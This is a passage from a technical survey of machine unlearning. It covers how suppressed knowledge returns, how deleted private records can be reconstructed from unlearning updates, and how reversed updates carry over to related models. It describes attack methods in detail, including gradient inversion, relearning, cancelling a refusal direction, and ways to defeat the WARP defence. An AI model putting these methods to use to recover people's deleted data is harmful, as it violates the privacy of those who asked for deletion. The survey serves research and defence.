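The estimated direction came from comparing activations on prompts the model refused with activations on prompts it answered. It was only about 9 degrees from the true direction but recovered less than half as much, possibly because projecting out a direction 9 degrees off leaves about 15% of the shift in place. This gives some support to Shen and colleagues' idea that precise facts tolerate little error, even though their conclusion about reversal did not hold for this model. The angle may not explain the whole gap, because the red-teamer also had to cancel the estimated direction at reduced strength to keep the model from producing garbage.

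The reinforcement-learning result is weaker evidence about where the knowledge was, because the reward depended on the right answers and so gave the model some information about them. Sampling gives the model no such information. Some questions offer only two choices, so guessing probably contributed to the 30%, but a model that had truly lost its knowledge of the contracts should rarely produce the right date.

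### An average shift taken from other facts

In both the RMU and LUNAR tests, the most successful directions came from the update that had hidden the tested knowledge. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* removed even that connection. As described earlier, it measured how activations shifted when a model unlearned one set of invented authors, and used that shift on a model that had unlearned different authors. At each chosen layer it replaced the activation h with

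h − α‖h‖g

where g is the average shift scaled to length 1 and α sets the strength.

Before unlearning, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 93% of English questions about the authors it would later be made to forget. Unlearning cut this by 90 points, and subtracting the average shift restored more than half of the loss. Gemma2-9B recovered about 90% of its loss. Random vectors of the same size recovered much less. The main unlearning method was DPO, but gradient ascent and NPO showed the same pattern.

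Another language model judged whether each written answer matched the true one, so the criticism of multiple-choice scores doesn't apply here. A shift computed from English questions also restored some answers in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. One would expect this if unlearning had left the facts intact and interfered with a later stage where the model puts them into words. Activations stayed close to their original values in the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the later ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

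Subtraction may have worked here because the experimenters measured the shift that unlearning produced and then tuned its strength. They tuned it on the forgotten questions, which an attacker without the answers could not do, so they present the recovery as an upper bound. The forget set was also small (1% of the authors), and the model had learned the facts in recent fine-tuning, so knowledge from pretraining may respond differently.

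### Recovery from the unlearned model alone

The researcher who read the RMU answers also tried to recover the knowledge without the update, by fine-tuning the unlearned Llama-3-8B models on school mathematics problems. The RMU model's biology score rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, recovering 92% of the loss, while its MMLU score fell slightly. Mathematics problems can't have taught the model biology. The models unlearned with other methods showed smaller or less clear gains. The score of one model that refused questions about the removed subject rose only from 35.2% to 40.4%. A gradient-ascent model with a retain term recovered its general abilities at the same time, so its gain is hard to interpret.

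Pruning, which sets weights to zero to make a model smaller, can apparently recover knowledge without training on any text. In *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, pruning 20% of the weights of a similar gradient-ascent model brought back nearly all the suppressed knowledge and raised general performance from 0.465 to 0.637. It is surprising that pruning would repair a model, so the result needs replication.

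*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tracked how a 6-billion-parameter model's internal representations changed during unlearning and further training. Gradient ascent lowered the model's score on the forget set from 78.90 to 0.00, and further training raised it to 78.21. The average distance between its representations and the original model's rose from 0 to 31.66 after unlearning, then fell to 1.04 after the further training. There is no particular reason to expect a model learning the material afresh to return so close to its old representations.

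*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* splits the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible. The attacker trains the model on one part and tests it with questions from the other, to avoid teaching it the answers during the attack. On WMDP cybersecurity questions, RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, and this attack brought it back to 54.6%.

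The paper's explanation, as described earlier, is that further training restores the dominant directions of the activations first. (These principal components need not match the singular vectors of the weight update.) Under a linear approximation, the share of unlearning's effect that further training reverses along component k is about

1 − exp(−cσk²T)

where σk² is the variance along that component, T is the length of the attack and c is a constant. An attack long enough to reverse 95% of the change along one component would reverse only about 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

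This suggests that concentrating the changes in the minor components could make unlearning more thorough. Combined with two other techniques, this approach lowered the cybersecurity score to 25.9%, and the attack raised it only to 31.6%. MMLU stayed within half a point of the original. Some unlearning methods therefore leave much less for an attacker to recover than RMU does, although a longer attack might recover more.

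### Which updates leave the knowledge behind

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) asked whether the update could be used to predict if forgotten data will return. They used image classifiers because they could retrain these from scratch for comparison. Their forget set consisted of atypical images, such as unusual pictures of aeroplanes, because a model retrained without ordinary images still recognises them. After unlearning, several methods scored around 50% on the forgotten images, about the same as the retrained model. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised their scores to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%.

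Two properties of the update predicted how easily an unlearned model recovered. The first was its length, ‖θu − θ0‖, with shorter updates making recovery easier. The second was whether accuracy stayed high along the straight line from the original model's weights to the unlearned model's. It did for vulnerable models, but it dropped between the original model and the retrained one. Length was the more reliable predictor. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods that moved the weights further, and these resisted recovery much better but had lower accuracy on ordinary test images.

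The length of an update is a poor guide on its own, because a random change to the weights can also be large. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some language models recovered little after further training only because their general behaviour had collapsed. The model unlearned with RMU was in better condition and regained about 27 percentage points.

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue that which weights move matters more than how far they move. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation that enters it. If an input channel is active on the forget set but inactive on the retain set, training on retain text can't change the weights attached to it, so it can't undo any unlearning done there. Their score is high when the squared entries of the update match a map of the weights important for the forget set and don't match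 a map of those important for the retain set.

Across 30 unlearned language models that still worked, they compared each predictor with how much of the removed text returned after training on both forget and retain data. The rank correlation was −0.36 for length and −0.78 for their score, where −1 would be perfect prediction. Without the models made with their own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.10 for length and −0.74 for the score. The score separates targeted edits from diffuse ones better than it ranks the diffuse methods, which include gradient ascent, NPO and RMU.

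Their own method sets selected weights to zero. At each of those positions, the entry in the update is 0 − W0, the deleted weight with its sign flipped, so the update contains all the numbers that were removed from the unlearned model. More generally, θu and Δ together always give back the original, so the update must supply whatever removed knowledge an attacker can't recover from the unlearned model. Making a model more resistant to further training therefore doesn't make its update safer to publish.

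## Reconstructing private records from the update

An attacker may also be able to reconstruct a record from the unlearning update Δ without getting any model to recite it. The developer computes Δ from the data they want to remove, so the attacker can try to work backwards from Δ to that data. This should be easiest when the developer updates the model for one person's deletion request, because Δ then depends on a single record.

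### One deletion from a simple model

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, start with linear regression, where the algebra is exact. The model predicts, say, a person's income as a weighted sum of their features. Let x be the features of someone who asks for deletion, and suppose the developer retrains the model without them. The update then satisfies

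−CΔ = αx

Here C is XᵀX plus a small regularisation term, where X is the training data with one row per person. The number α is proportional to the retrained model's prediction error for the person who left. Multiplying the update by C therefore gives that person's record, up to scale.

An attacker can easily find the scale because most linear models include a constant feature that equals 1 for every person. Suppose the features are age, weekly working hours and this constant, and the attacker computes −CΔ = (20, 22.5, 0.5). The last entry should be 1, so they divide every entry by 0.5 and get (40, 45, 1), which describes a 40-year-old who works 45 hours a week.

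C depends on private data, but it only describes how the features vary together, so an attacker can estimate it well using public data from the same population. On census data from New York, California and Texas, Bertran and colleagues reconstructed the removed people's features almost perfectly. The models were crude and explained only about 30% of the variation in income. An attacker with just one of them could hardly do better than chance at telling who was in the training data, so exact retraining caused nearly all of the leakage.

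The formula also implies that removing some people changes the model more than removing others. If the retrained model predicts someone's income correctly without having seen them, α is zero and removing them changes nothing, so unusual people are the most exposed to reconstruction.

For other models, Bertran and colleagues use the influence-function approximation described earlier, Δ ≈ H⁻¹g_f, where H is the matrix of second derivatives on the remaining data. Multiplying by H gives HΔ ≈ g_f, the gradient of the removed record. This is much easier than the developer's calculation, because software can multiply H by a vector without storing or inverting the matrix. The reconstructions were less accurate for models that classify people as high or low earners, though many were still very similar to the deleted records. For image classifiers with one trained layer on top of fixed random features,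 the reconstructed pictures visibly resembled the deleted ones.

### Searching for an input that fits the gradient

A gradient can contain the input that produced it. Suppose a layer computes Wx + b, and let e be the derivative of the loss with respect to each output. For a single record, the gradient for W is exᵀ and the gradient for b is e, so each row of the W gradient is x multiplied by the corresponding entry of e. If the layer is the first in the network, x is the record itself, and dividing a row by its entry of e recovers it whenever that entry is nonzero.

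Image networks reuse the same weights across many patches of a picture, which mixes the copies together, so attackers search for the input instead, a method called gradient inversion. The attacker starts from random noise, computes the gradient this fake image would produce in the original model, compares it with the target gradient, and changes the pixels to improve the match. After many repetitions, the fake image may resemble the real one.

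Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, applied this to unlearning by using the difference between the two models as the target. For a gradient ascent update, their search amounts to minimising

−cos(∇ℓ(x′; θ0), Δ) + a·TV(x′)

where x′ is the fake image and cos is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The attacker doesn't know the developer's step size, so only the direction has to match. TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth images over static, and a sets how much this matters.

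Hu and colleagues trained networks on 80% of an image dataset, fine-tuned them on the rest and then unlearned one image. When the unlearning was a single gradient step, the search recovered recognisable objects on all three datasets. The search mostly failed when the fine-tuning was instead repeated without the image, which they attribute to randomness in training. In that case it recovered recognisable images only if the fine-tuning set was tiny, for example eight images. Linear regression doesn't have this randomness because retraining always finds the same single best set of weights.

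The search also worked less well after more rounds of fine-tuning, and much less well when one update removed many images. Hu and colleagues selected five readable reconstructions to show for an update that removed 128 images.

They tried three defences: adding noise, deleting the smallest weights, and briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model on 100 other images. They measured reconstruction quality with LPIPS, a distance between images based on a neural network's internal features, and regard a reconstruction as blurred at 0.5 or above. They conclude that all three defences heavily reduce the model's accuracy, but in their own results, fine-tuning at one learning rate raised LPIPS to 0.56 while accuracy improved by 6%. This makes sense because fine-tuning adds other images' gradients to Δ, so the attacker no longer has a clean target.

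### Separating the forget gradient from the rest

Unlearning methods that also train on the retain set add such gradients anyway. Maheri and colleagues designed their attack for these mixed updates, which, as described earlier, are roughly

Δ ≈ η(αg_f − g_r)

where g_r is the retain gradient and α is now the weight on forgetting. An attacker who inverts Δ directly is looking for one image that explains several images' gradients at once.

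For example, suppose each gradient has two components, the first for a direction that retained images use heavily and the second for one that they hardly use. If g_f = (1, 2), g_r = (4, 0) and α = 1, the update points along (−3, 2). Its cosine similarity with g_f is 0.12, so searching for an image with a matching gradient would give a poor reconstruction. If the attacker deletes the first component, the remaining vector, (0, 2), has a similarity of 0.89 with g_f. The deletion removes information that the forgotten image shares with the retained ones, but preserves the information that distinguishes it from them.

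To find the directions to delete, Maheri and colleagues take 100 images from the training data and compute their gradients in both models. Singular value decomposition then gives the main directions of those gradients in each model. Let Π_0 be the projection onto the main directions for the original model and Π_u the projection for the unlearned one. Up to a constant factor, their estimate of the forget gradient is

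Π_0(I − Π_u)Δ

The part in brackets removes directions that are still active after unlearning, and Π_0 keeps only those that were active before it.

Maheri and colleagues justify this by saying that unlearning weakens the forgotten record's gradient. That is doubtful for gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the record and so tends to increase its gradient. The filter may work simply because most of the 100 images are retained ones, whose gradients show where the retain part of the update lies.

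The attack was tested on ResNet-18, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In each of 100 trials, the developer removed one photograph by gradient ascent with a retain term, using only five retained photographs. The attacker knew the category of the removed photograph and used an image generator to keep the guesses realistic.

| Target of the search | Signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (higher is better) | Mean squared pixel error | LPIPS (lower is better) |
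|---|---|---|---|
| Raw update | 8.28 | 0.174 | 0.630 |
| Filtered update | 10.74 | 0.100 | 0.564 |
| Filtered update, with the defence described below | 7.38 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Filtering cut the pixel error by more than 40%, but the reconstructed images are still poor. For a picture whose pixel values are spread evenly from black to white, a plain grey rectangle would score about 10.8 decibels. The LPIPS gain is better evidence that the images improved in content, though the known category and the image generator may account for much of the resemblance. The experiment therefore supports the idea that an attacker can partly separate the forget gradient from a mixed update, but it doesn't show that someone could identify a person from the result.

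### Moving the weights without changing the predictions

WARP, a defence by Maheri and colleagues, works because very different weights can give the same predictions. Consider a neuron with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. With the usual activation function, which passes positive numbers through unchanged, an input of 1 gives an output of 6. If the developer multiplies the incoming weight by 4 and divides the outgoing one by 4, the weights become 8 and 0.75 and the output is still 6. An attacker who subtracts the old weights from the new ones gets 6 and −2.25, although nothing has been unlearned. Doing this to many neurons hides the forget gradient among much larger changes.

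A second version of the defence moves weights only in directions that barely affect predictions on the retained data, though predictions on other data may still change. It chooses moves that shrink the gradients of the forgotten records and take the weights further from the original. It shrinks these gradients because, in Maheri and colleagues' tests, records with larger gradients in the original model were easier to detect after unlearning. The developer alternates these moves with ordinary unlearning steps.

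The paper's main figures are reductions in attacker advantage of up to 64% for attackers who see only outputs and up to 92% for those who have the weights. Both figures are for membership inference, in which the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developer removed it. Attacks are scored by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the attack ranks a forgotten record above one the model never saw. Guessing scores 0.5, so the advantage is the amount above 0.5. The reductions below are calculated from the scores in the paper.

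| Unlearning method | AUC from outputs, before and after WARP | Cut in advantage | AUC from weights, before and after WARP | Cut in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent with a retain term | 0.545, 0.516 | 64% | 0.642, 0.614 | 20% |
| SCRUB (imitates the original model on retained data) | 0.543, 0.526 | 40% | 0.700, 0.657 | 22% |
| Ascent in directions that avoid the retain set | 0.636, 0.631 | 4% | 0.659, 0.533 | 79% |
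| SalUn (changes only selected weights) | 0.572, 0.565 | 10% | 0.721, 0.705 | 7% |
| SRF-ON (adjusts updates to protect retained data) | 0.509, 0.506 | 33% | 0.670, 0.629 | 24% |
| Bad teacher (imitates a corrupted model) | 0.725, 0.661 | 28% | 0.938, 0.907 | 7% |

The 64% fall is correct, but the advantage was already small before it. The 92% is for ascent that avoids the retain set, but that method's scores give 79%. For most methods, the defence gives modest protection against an attacker who has the weights. With the bad teacher method, that attacker still succeeds about nine times in ten after the defence.

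WARP preserved test accuracy better than adding random noise did. Adding enough noise to lower the output-based AUC to 0.523 reduced test accuracy to 68%, while ascent with WARP lowered the AUC to 0.516 and kept accuracy at 80%.

Maheri and colleagues used the rescaling version of the defence to test reconstruction. The squared error roughly doubled, and the reconstruction was worse than one made by inverting the raw update of an undefended model. They also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and searches for the scaling factors and the image at the same time. This attacker did somewhat better when the factors stayed close to 1, but no better at the wider spread used in the main test.

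An attacker might do better by estimating the rescaling directly. Ordinary unlearning barely changes a weight of 2, so an attacker who sees it become 8 can guess that it was multiplied by 4 and divide that factor out, working through the network one layer at a time. If this works, rescaling alone would offer little protection against someone with both models. Neither version of the defense prevents plain reversal, because subtracting all of Δ undoes the defensive moves along with the unlearning.

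### Finding out what kind of record the developer removed

An attacker who can't reconstruct a record may still learn its category. Hu and colleagues showed this for a user who can query both models but can't access their weights. For each category, the user makes ten artificial images that the original model classifies with near certainty, then submits the same images to the unlearned model. The user guesses that the removed images came from the category whose confidence drops most. The test used a model fine-tuned on 512 photographs in ten categories. The developer removed images from each category in turn, and the table shows how many of the ten categories the user identified correctly.

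| Share of the category removed | After one-step unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (about five images) | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 50% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 100% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The attack therefore works against retraining too, but mainly when a large part of a category disappears.

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* describes an attack that does not need the original model, so the parameter differences it uses are not Δ. The attacker copies the unlearned model's lower layers and trains new final layers on small samples of data, each from a different category. The attacker then compares each new final layer with the unlearned model's own, either by taking their dot product or by giving their difference to a decision tree. A final layer trained on a retained category should resemble the unlearned model's, and one trained on the forgotten category should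 not. The paper proves this under strong assumptions, including that different categories have perpendicular features. The dot product is then positive for retained categories and zero for the forgotten one.

An attacker without any data can instead search, for each category, for an input that makes the model as confident as possible in that category. These inputs look like noise to a person, but the model's confidence is noticeably lower for the forgotten category. The paper reports that its attacks identified the forgotten category effectively in tests on four image datasets and five unlearning methods. It covers only the removal of whole categories. In a face-recognition system, a category may be one person, so identifying the forgotten category would reveal who asked for deletion.

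People whose records stay in the training data can lose privacy too. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) compared outputs from before and after unlearning. They could tell forgotten, retained and unseen records apart with up to 95.6% accuracy in one setting.

### How far this carries to language models

Maheri and colleagues leave language models to future work, and a realistic language-model update is far messier than the ones in these experiments.

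A layer processes each token separately, so a medical note of 200 tokens adds 200 products of the form exᵀ to the gradient, and a batch of deletion requests adds thousands. A short note may still be recoverable. If the layer is several thousand numbers wide and the developer took one plain gradient step, every row of the update is a weighted sum of the same 200 input vectors. An attacker could in principle go through the vocabulary and check which tokens' vectors fit those sums.

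The developer's normal training procedure would obscure that pattern. After AdamW's rescaling, the rows are no longer simple mixtures of the inputs, and further steps and training on the retain set add other gradients to the update.

Text is also discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly darker and see whether the match improves, but can't make a word slightly closer to "asthma" because there are no values between words. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, conclude that the search used for images doesn't work for text, so they select existing documents instead. They studied updates from ordinary fine-tuning, not unlearning.

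Their method searches for a set of public texts whose combined gradients would move the original model towards the fine-tuned one. Choosing the best individual matches gives near-duplicates, so the method picks texts one at a time, accounting for those already chosen. To account for the many training steps, it also computes gradients at points on the straight line between the two models.

In one test, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort news articles into four topics. The method chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on those. This copy reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for passages chosen at random and 88% for the real training data. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on web documents, training on the selected texts lowered perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, close to the 2.0 reached with the real data.

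The selected texts were useful substitutes for the real data but were hardly more similar to it than random texts. In the Llama test, vocabulary overlap with the real data was 85.0% for the selected texts and 85.1% for random ones. An attacker using this method would learn what sort of data had a similar effect on the model but would not recover anyone's record.

The threat is greater if the attacker already has a list of candidates that includes the real data. When Morris and colleagues mixed some of the true training texts into the pool, the selection came closer to the real dataset as the share of true texts rose. Part of this improvement would occur even with random selection, because the pool contains more true texts. Still, an attacker might use the same approach to find out which of several thousand news articles a publisher had asked a developer to remove, though private medical notes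 would not normally be on a list of candidates.

Selection also worked better when the model was fine-tuned with plain gradient descent than with AdamW, which fits the argument that AdamW's separate rescaling of each parameter obscures the gradient.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a model to describe its own update. They also worked only with fine-tuning, making 4,760 small updates to a language model that each taught it to bring up a particular topic whenever a prompt began with a secret code. They used 4,660 of these updates to train one further adapter that makes a modified model name its topic when asked. On the other 100 updates, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on the modified model's replies to 20 ordinary questions.

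The same approach worked for more complicated content. Goel and colleagues trained 8,860 updates, each on 100 invented news stories about one event with the headline left out, and trained another adapter to supply the headline. On updates it had not seen, this adapter outperformed asking the model to write a story and summarising it. However, an adapter trained to name hidden topics was useless for headlines, and vice versa. Each adapter gives the gist of the training data rather than its wording.

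These results show that an update made from many records over many steps can still hold information about its subject, even if the exact text does not survive. An attacker who knows a developer's unlearning method could imitate Goel and colleagues by running that method on thousands of invented records and training an adapter to interpret the resulting updates. But the adapter relies on the modified model to name the topic, and unlearning may have damaged that ability. The attacker could get around this by applying the reversed update to the original model, since reversing a gradient ascent update should make it more like ordinary learning. Neither study tested this. If it worked, it would probably reveal a diagnosis more easily than the text of a medical note, and if the update was made at one patient's request, the diagnosis alone would be a serious leak.

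## Applying a reversed update to related models

Someone who has an unlearning update Δ can subtract it from any model whose weight matrices have the same shapes. The effect depends on how that model is related to the original and on what knowledge it already contains. In the table, δ is the weight change from ordinary fine-tuning, and Δ′ is the update from a second developer's unlearning.

| Second model | Result of subtracting Δ | What this could do |
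|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the unlearned model (θu + δ) | θ0 + δ | Lift suppression the model inherited |
| Fine-tuned from the original (θ0 + δ) | (θ0 − Δ) + δ | Strengthen knowledge it already has |
| The original, unlearned separately (θ0 + Δ′) | θ0 + Δ′ − Δ | Lift suppression, if Δ and Δ′ are similar |
| Another version from the same family | No simpler form | Any of the above, or supply knowledge it lacks, if the weights correspond |
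| Different starting weights or architecture | No simpler form, or impossible to compute | Probably only damage, unless someone first translates Δ |

Suppose a developer releases an unlearned model, θu, and a hospital fine-tunes it to write discharge letters, changing its weights by δ. Subtracting Δ from the hospital's model gives θ0 + δ, the original model plus the hospital's changes, whatever unlearning method the developer used. This recovers no removed knowledge beyond what the original had, but it combines that knowledge with the hospital's training. The result works only if δ, which the hospital trained on θu, still has its intended effect when added to θ0.

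Subtracting the whole update could also overshoot. Fine-tuning alone sometimes undoes part of the unlearning, as training on mathematics problems did for an RMU model. If the hospital's training had moved the weights back by a fraction k of Δ, subtracting all of Δ would leave the model at s = −k, past the original.

### Why common ancestry matters

A weight's position in a file has no fixed meaning across separately trained models. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, explain this through permutation symmetry. Take a layer that computes σ(Wx + b), where σ is the activation function, and let V be the matrix that reads its output. Reordering the layer's neurons with a permutation matrix P gives the weights

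PW, Pb and VPᵀ

and the network's output stays the same, because PᵀP is the identity. A layer of 4,096 neurons has so many equivalent orderings that their number has about 13,000 digits.

Two models trained from different random weights will generally end up with their neurons in different orders. If the seventh neuron responds to drug names in one model and to football in the other, an update that weakens the first model's response to drug names will interfere with the second model's response to football. Fine-tuning usually changes weights too little to reorder neurons, so the neurons of models recently fine-tuned from the same model usually still match by position.

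Maheri and colleagues' WARP defence uses a similar symmetry, rescaling neurons. This doesn't prevent plain reversal, but it could interfere with reversal in the hospital's model, because the hospital would have trained δ on rescaled weights and computing θ0 + δ would add it to weights on the old scale. Someone with both θ0 and θu could try to estimate the scaling factors and correct δ.

### Moving fine-tuning updates between versions

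Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested plain addition, which needed only the weights, on two versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They subtracted each version's base model from its Instruct model, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions, and added the difference to the other version's base model.

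| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | Following instructions (IFEval) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 36.4 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 base + update from 3.0 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 83.3 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 80.5 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.0 base | 55.6 | 17.3 | 34.5 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.0 base + update from 3.1 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 76.6 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 76.6 | 64.9 |

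Llama 3.0 with the update from 3.1 did much better at competition maths than Llama 3.0 Instruct. Llama 3.1 with the update from 3.0 gained only enough to match Llama 3.0 Instruct. A transferred update therefore seems to bring roughly the level of skill that the original training produced. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish and added the resulting weight change to Llama 3.1 Instruct, whose score on a Turkish exam rose from 27.7 to 43.2. The same procedure gave a smaller gain for Malagasy and none for Sinhala, where the newer model was already better than the fine-tuned older one.

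*Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from the same operation, which requires the two models to have the same configuration and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). At 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with the Llama 3 update added reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's performance.

They also moved an update that contained specialist knowledge. A medical version of Llama 3 averaged 93.0 on six medical and biology exams, compared with 77.5 for Llama 3 Instruct. Adding the medical update to the Llama 3.1 base model gave 89.8. Llama 3.1 may already have contained much of this medical knowledge, so the test can't show whether the update supplied facts or helped the model use facts it already had.

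Another test by Cao and colleagues is closer to the hospital example. They trained the Llama 3.1 base model on a document it had never seen, then added the existing Instruct update. The resulting model answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the document, while the ordinary Instruct model answered none. The update therefore worked on a base model that had since been trained further, and the model could still use its new knowledge.

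Across their experiments, a simple sum predicted the score of a combined model very well:

score of target + (score of fine-tuned source − score of source)

It explained over 99% of the variation in scores. They also multiplied the update by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 and usually found the best performance near 1. They did not test negative factors.

An update from one model may not work on another, even if both descend from the same model. Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from one pretraining run of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics data. They then added the update from each checkpoint to the others. The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on the GSM8K math benchmark before any fine-tuning.

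| Source of the update added to the last checkpoint | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| 6,000 steps earlier, in the same training stage | 77.1 |
| End of the previous stage | 70.3 |
| Middle of the previous stage | 17.3 |
| Early in the previous stage | 19.6 |
| The last checkpoint itself (ordinary fine-tuning) | 75.5 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when two models are close to each other in a linearly connected region, where models on the straight line between them also perform well. An unlearning run is usually short, so θ0 and θu are probably close enough for the hospital's δ to work on both. A successor with months of further pretraining may be too far away.

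Further fine-tuning raised the score of even the worst of these combinations from 17.3 to 78.7. An attacker could try the same after transferring a reversed update to a related model, but fine-tuning on the removed material would teach the model that material directly, so the attacker might not need the update.

### Translating an update for an unrelated model

For models without matching weights, three methods try to translate the update before applying it. TransFusion, from the paper that explains permutation symmetry, reorders the update to fit the target. It first pairs attention heads (the parallel units that combine information from different tokens) by comparing their singular values, which reordering doesn't change. It then matches the neurons within each pair.

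*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) presents GradFix, which doesn't change the order. It computes the target model's gradients on a few labelled examples and keeps only the entries of the update whose direction lowers the target's loss. To first order, the remaining update can't raise the loss on those examples.

Theseus goes further and allows the two models to have layers of different widths. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, run the same inputs through both models and find the rotations that best line up their activations. If T_in and T_out are the rotations for a layer's inputs and outputs, an update τ_A from the first model becomes

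τ_B = T_out τ_A T_inᵀ

The table compares the methods on CLIP models, which match images with text descriptions. Each score is an average over several image-classification tasks. The tasks and targets differ between rows, so only scores in the same row can be meaningfully compared.

| Method | What it needs besides the update | Target before | Update added without translation | Translated update added |
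|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | Both base models, with the same architecture | 46.5 | 37.7 | 49.0 |
| GradFix | The same architecture, one labelled example per class and the target's gradients | 54.4 | 54.8 | 64.5 |
| Theseus | Activations from both models on 1,600 images | 58.8 | 58.5 (padded with zeros to fit) | 69.5 |

Fine-tuning the targets directly gave 94.7 in the GradFix test and 90.4 in the Theseus test, so translation recovered about a quarter to a third of the possible gain.

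GradFix also worked between two versions of the language model T5. With 50 labelled examples per class, it raised average accuracy on five text-classification tasks from 43.5 to 58.5, compared with 42.1 for plain addition and 89.4 for full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on only those labelled examples gave 42.3, so the gain did not come from the examples alone. To use GradFix with a reversed update, an attacker would need some of the removed questions and their answers, and might then recover other removed answers.

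Theseus does not need labelled data for the alignment, though the experiments used it to choose the size of the update. Theseus also transferred an update from a 3-billion-parameter T5 model to a smaller one. With the smaller model's weights frozen and a new classifier trained on 20 batches of text, average accuracy rose from 57.9 to 79.9.

A rough alignment is enough for sorting text or images into a few categories, but recalling a patient's date of birth probably requires a much more exact one. In the LUNAR test, an error of only 9 degrees in the direction seemed to eliminate more than half of the answers.

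### Erasure adapters on other models

The most direct evidence on moving an unlearning update comes from image generators. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, trained small adapters to erase concepts such as the cartoon dog Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. In each layer they change the output Wx to

Wx + (v·x)r

where v detects the concept in the input x and r is the change to make when it appears. This is the same detector-and-shift structure as LUNAR's update.

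Lyu and colleagues then attached the adapters, without retraining, to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and three popular community models. Their sample images show the concept disappearing while other content stays much the same. They are good evidence that erasure can carry over between closely related models, but they don't measure how often it fails. Lyu and colleagues also erased concepts from two later models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, but don't say they did so by moving an existing adapter.

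They did not reverse the adapters, but the training objective indicates what might happen. These generators make an image by repeatedly predicting and removing noise. Let e_t be the original model's prediction for a prompt naming the concept and e_s its prediction for an empty prompt. The adapter trains the model to predict

e_s − η(e_t − e_s)

for the concept prompt, where η sets the strength of erasure. This changes the original prediction by −(1 + η)(e_t − e_s). If outputs changed in proportion to the adapter, reversing its sign would give e_s + (2 + η)(e_t − e_s). At η = 1, that is three times the original difference between Snoopy and an empty prompt. A related model that can draw Snoopy might exaggerate him. One that had never learned to draw him would be unlikely to learn from a single detector and a single shift per layer.

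Some work on language models has transferred updates in the forgetting direction. Cai and colleagues' method, described earlier, computes a forget vector from one checkpoint and subtracts it from a later one. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) used a task vector from the small model Phi-1.5 to unlearn one text. Performance also fell on a closely related text, and fell less on a less related one. In *Recover-to-Forget*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) transfer between models a decoder that estimates full gradients from the gradients of a LoRA adapter. This helps a developer unlearn in a second model, but it doesn't test whether a finished update works there.

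No one appears to have published a test of a reversed unlearning update on a second language model.

### Which reversed updates should carry over

The existing evidence applies almost directly to task-vector negation, because the reversed update is an ordinary fine-tuning update on the forget set, multiplied by a positive scale. If its length is reasonable, it should work on nearby models about as well as the Llama updates did. It could also supply knowledge that the target model lacks, because the developer made it by training a model on the removed material.

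With gradient ascent, the result depends on how similar the two models' gradients are. If one ascent step gave Δ = ηg_f and the second model's gradient on the same text is g_φ, subtracting Δ changes the second model's loss by about

−η g_f·g_φ

Closely related models should have similar gradients, so the reversed update should lower the loss. For models with unrelated weights, the dot product of the gradients will usually be small relative to their lengths. The same reasoning applies to short NPO runs. A long gradient ascent run also causes damage specific to the model it was run on, and reversing that damage in another model may only add new damage.

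If two developers removed the same text from the same original model by brief gradient ascent, one's reversed update should largely cancel the other's update, but this is less likely if they removed different texts. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning updates from different data were nearly perpendicular, while the Llama 3 and 3.1 Instruct updates, whose training data overlapped, were clearly similar. However, the activation shift in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* restored facts that were not used to compute it, so unlearning runs on different texts may still suppress knowledge in similar ways.

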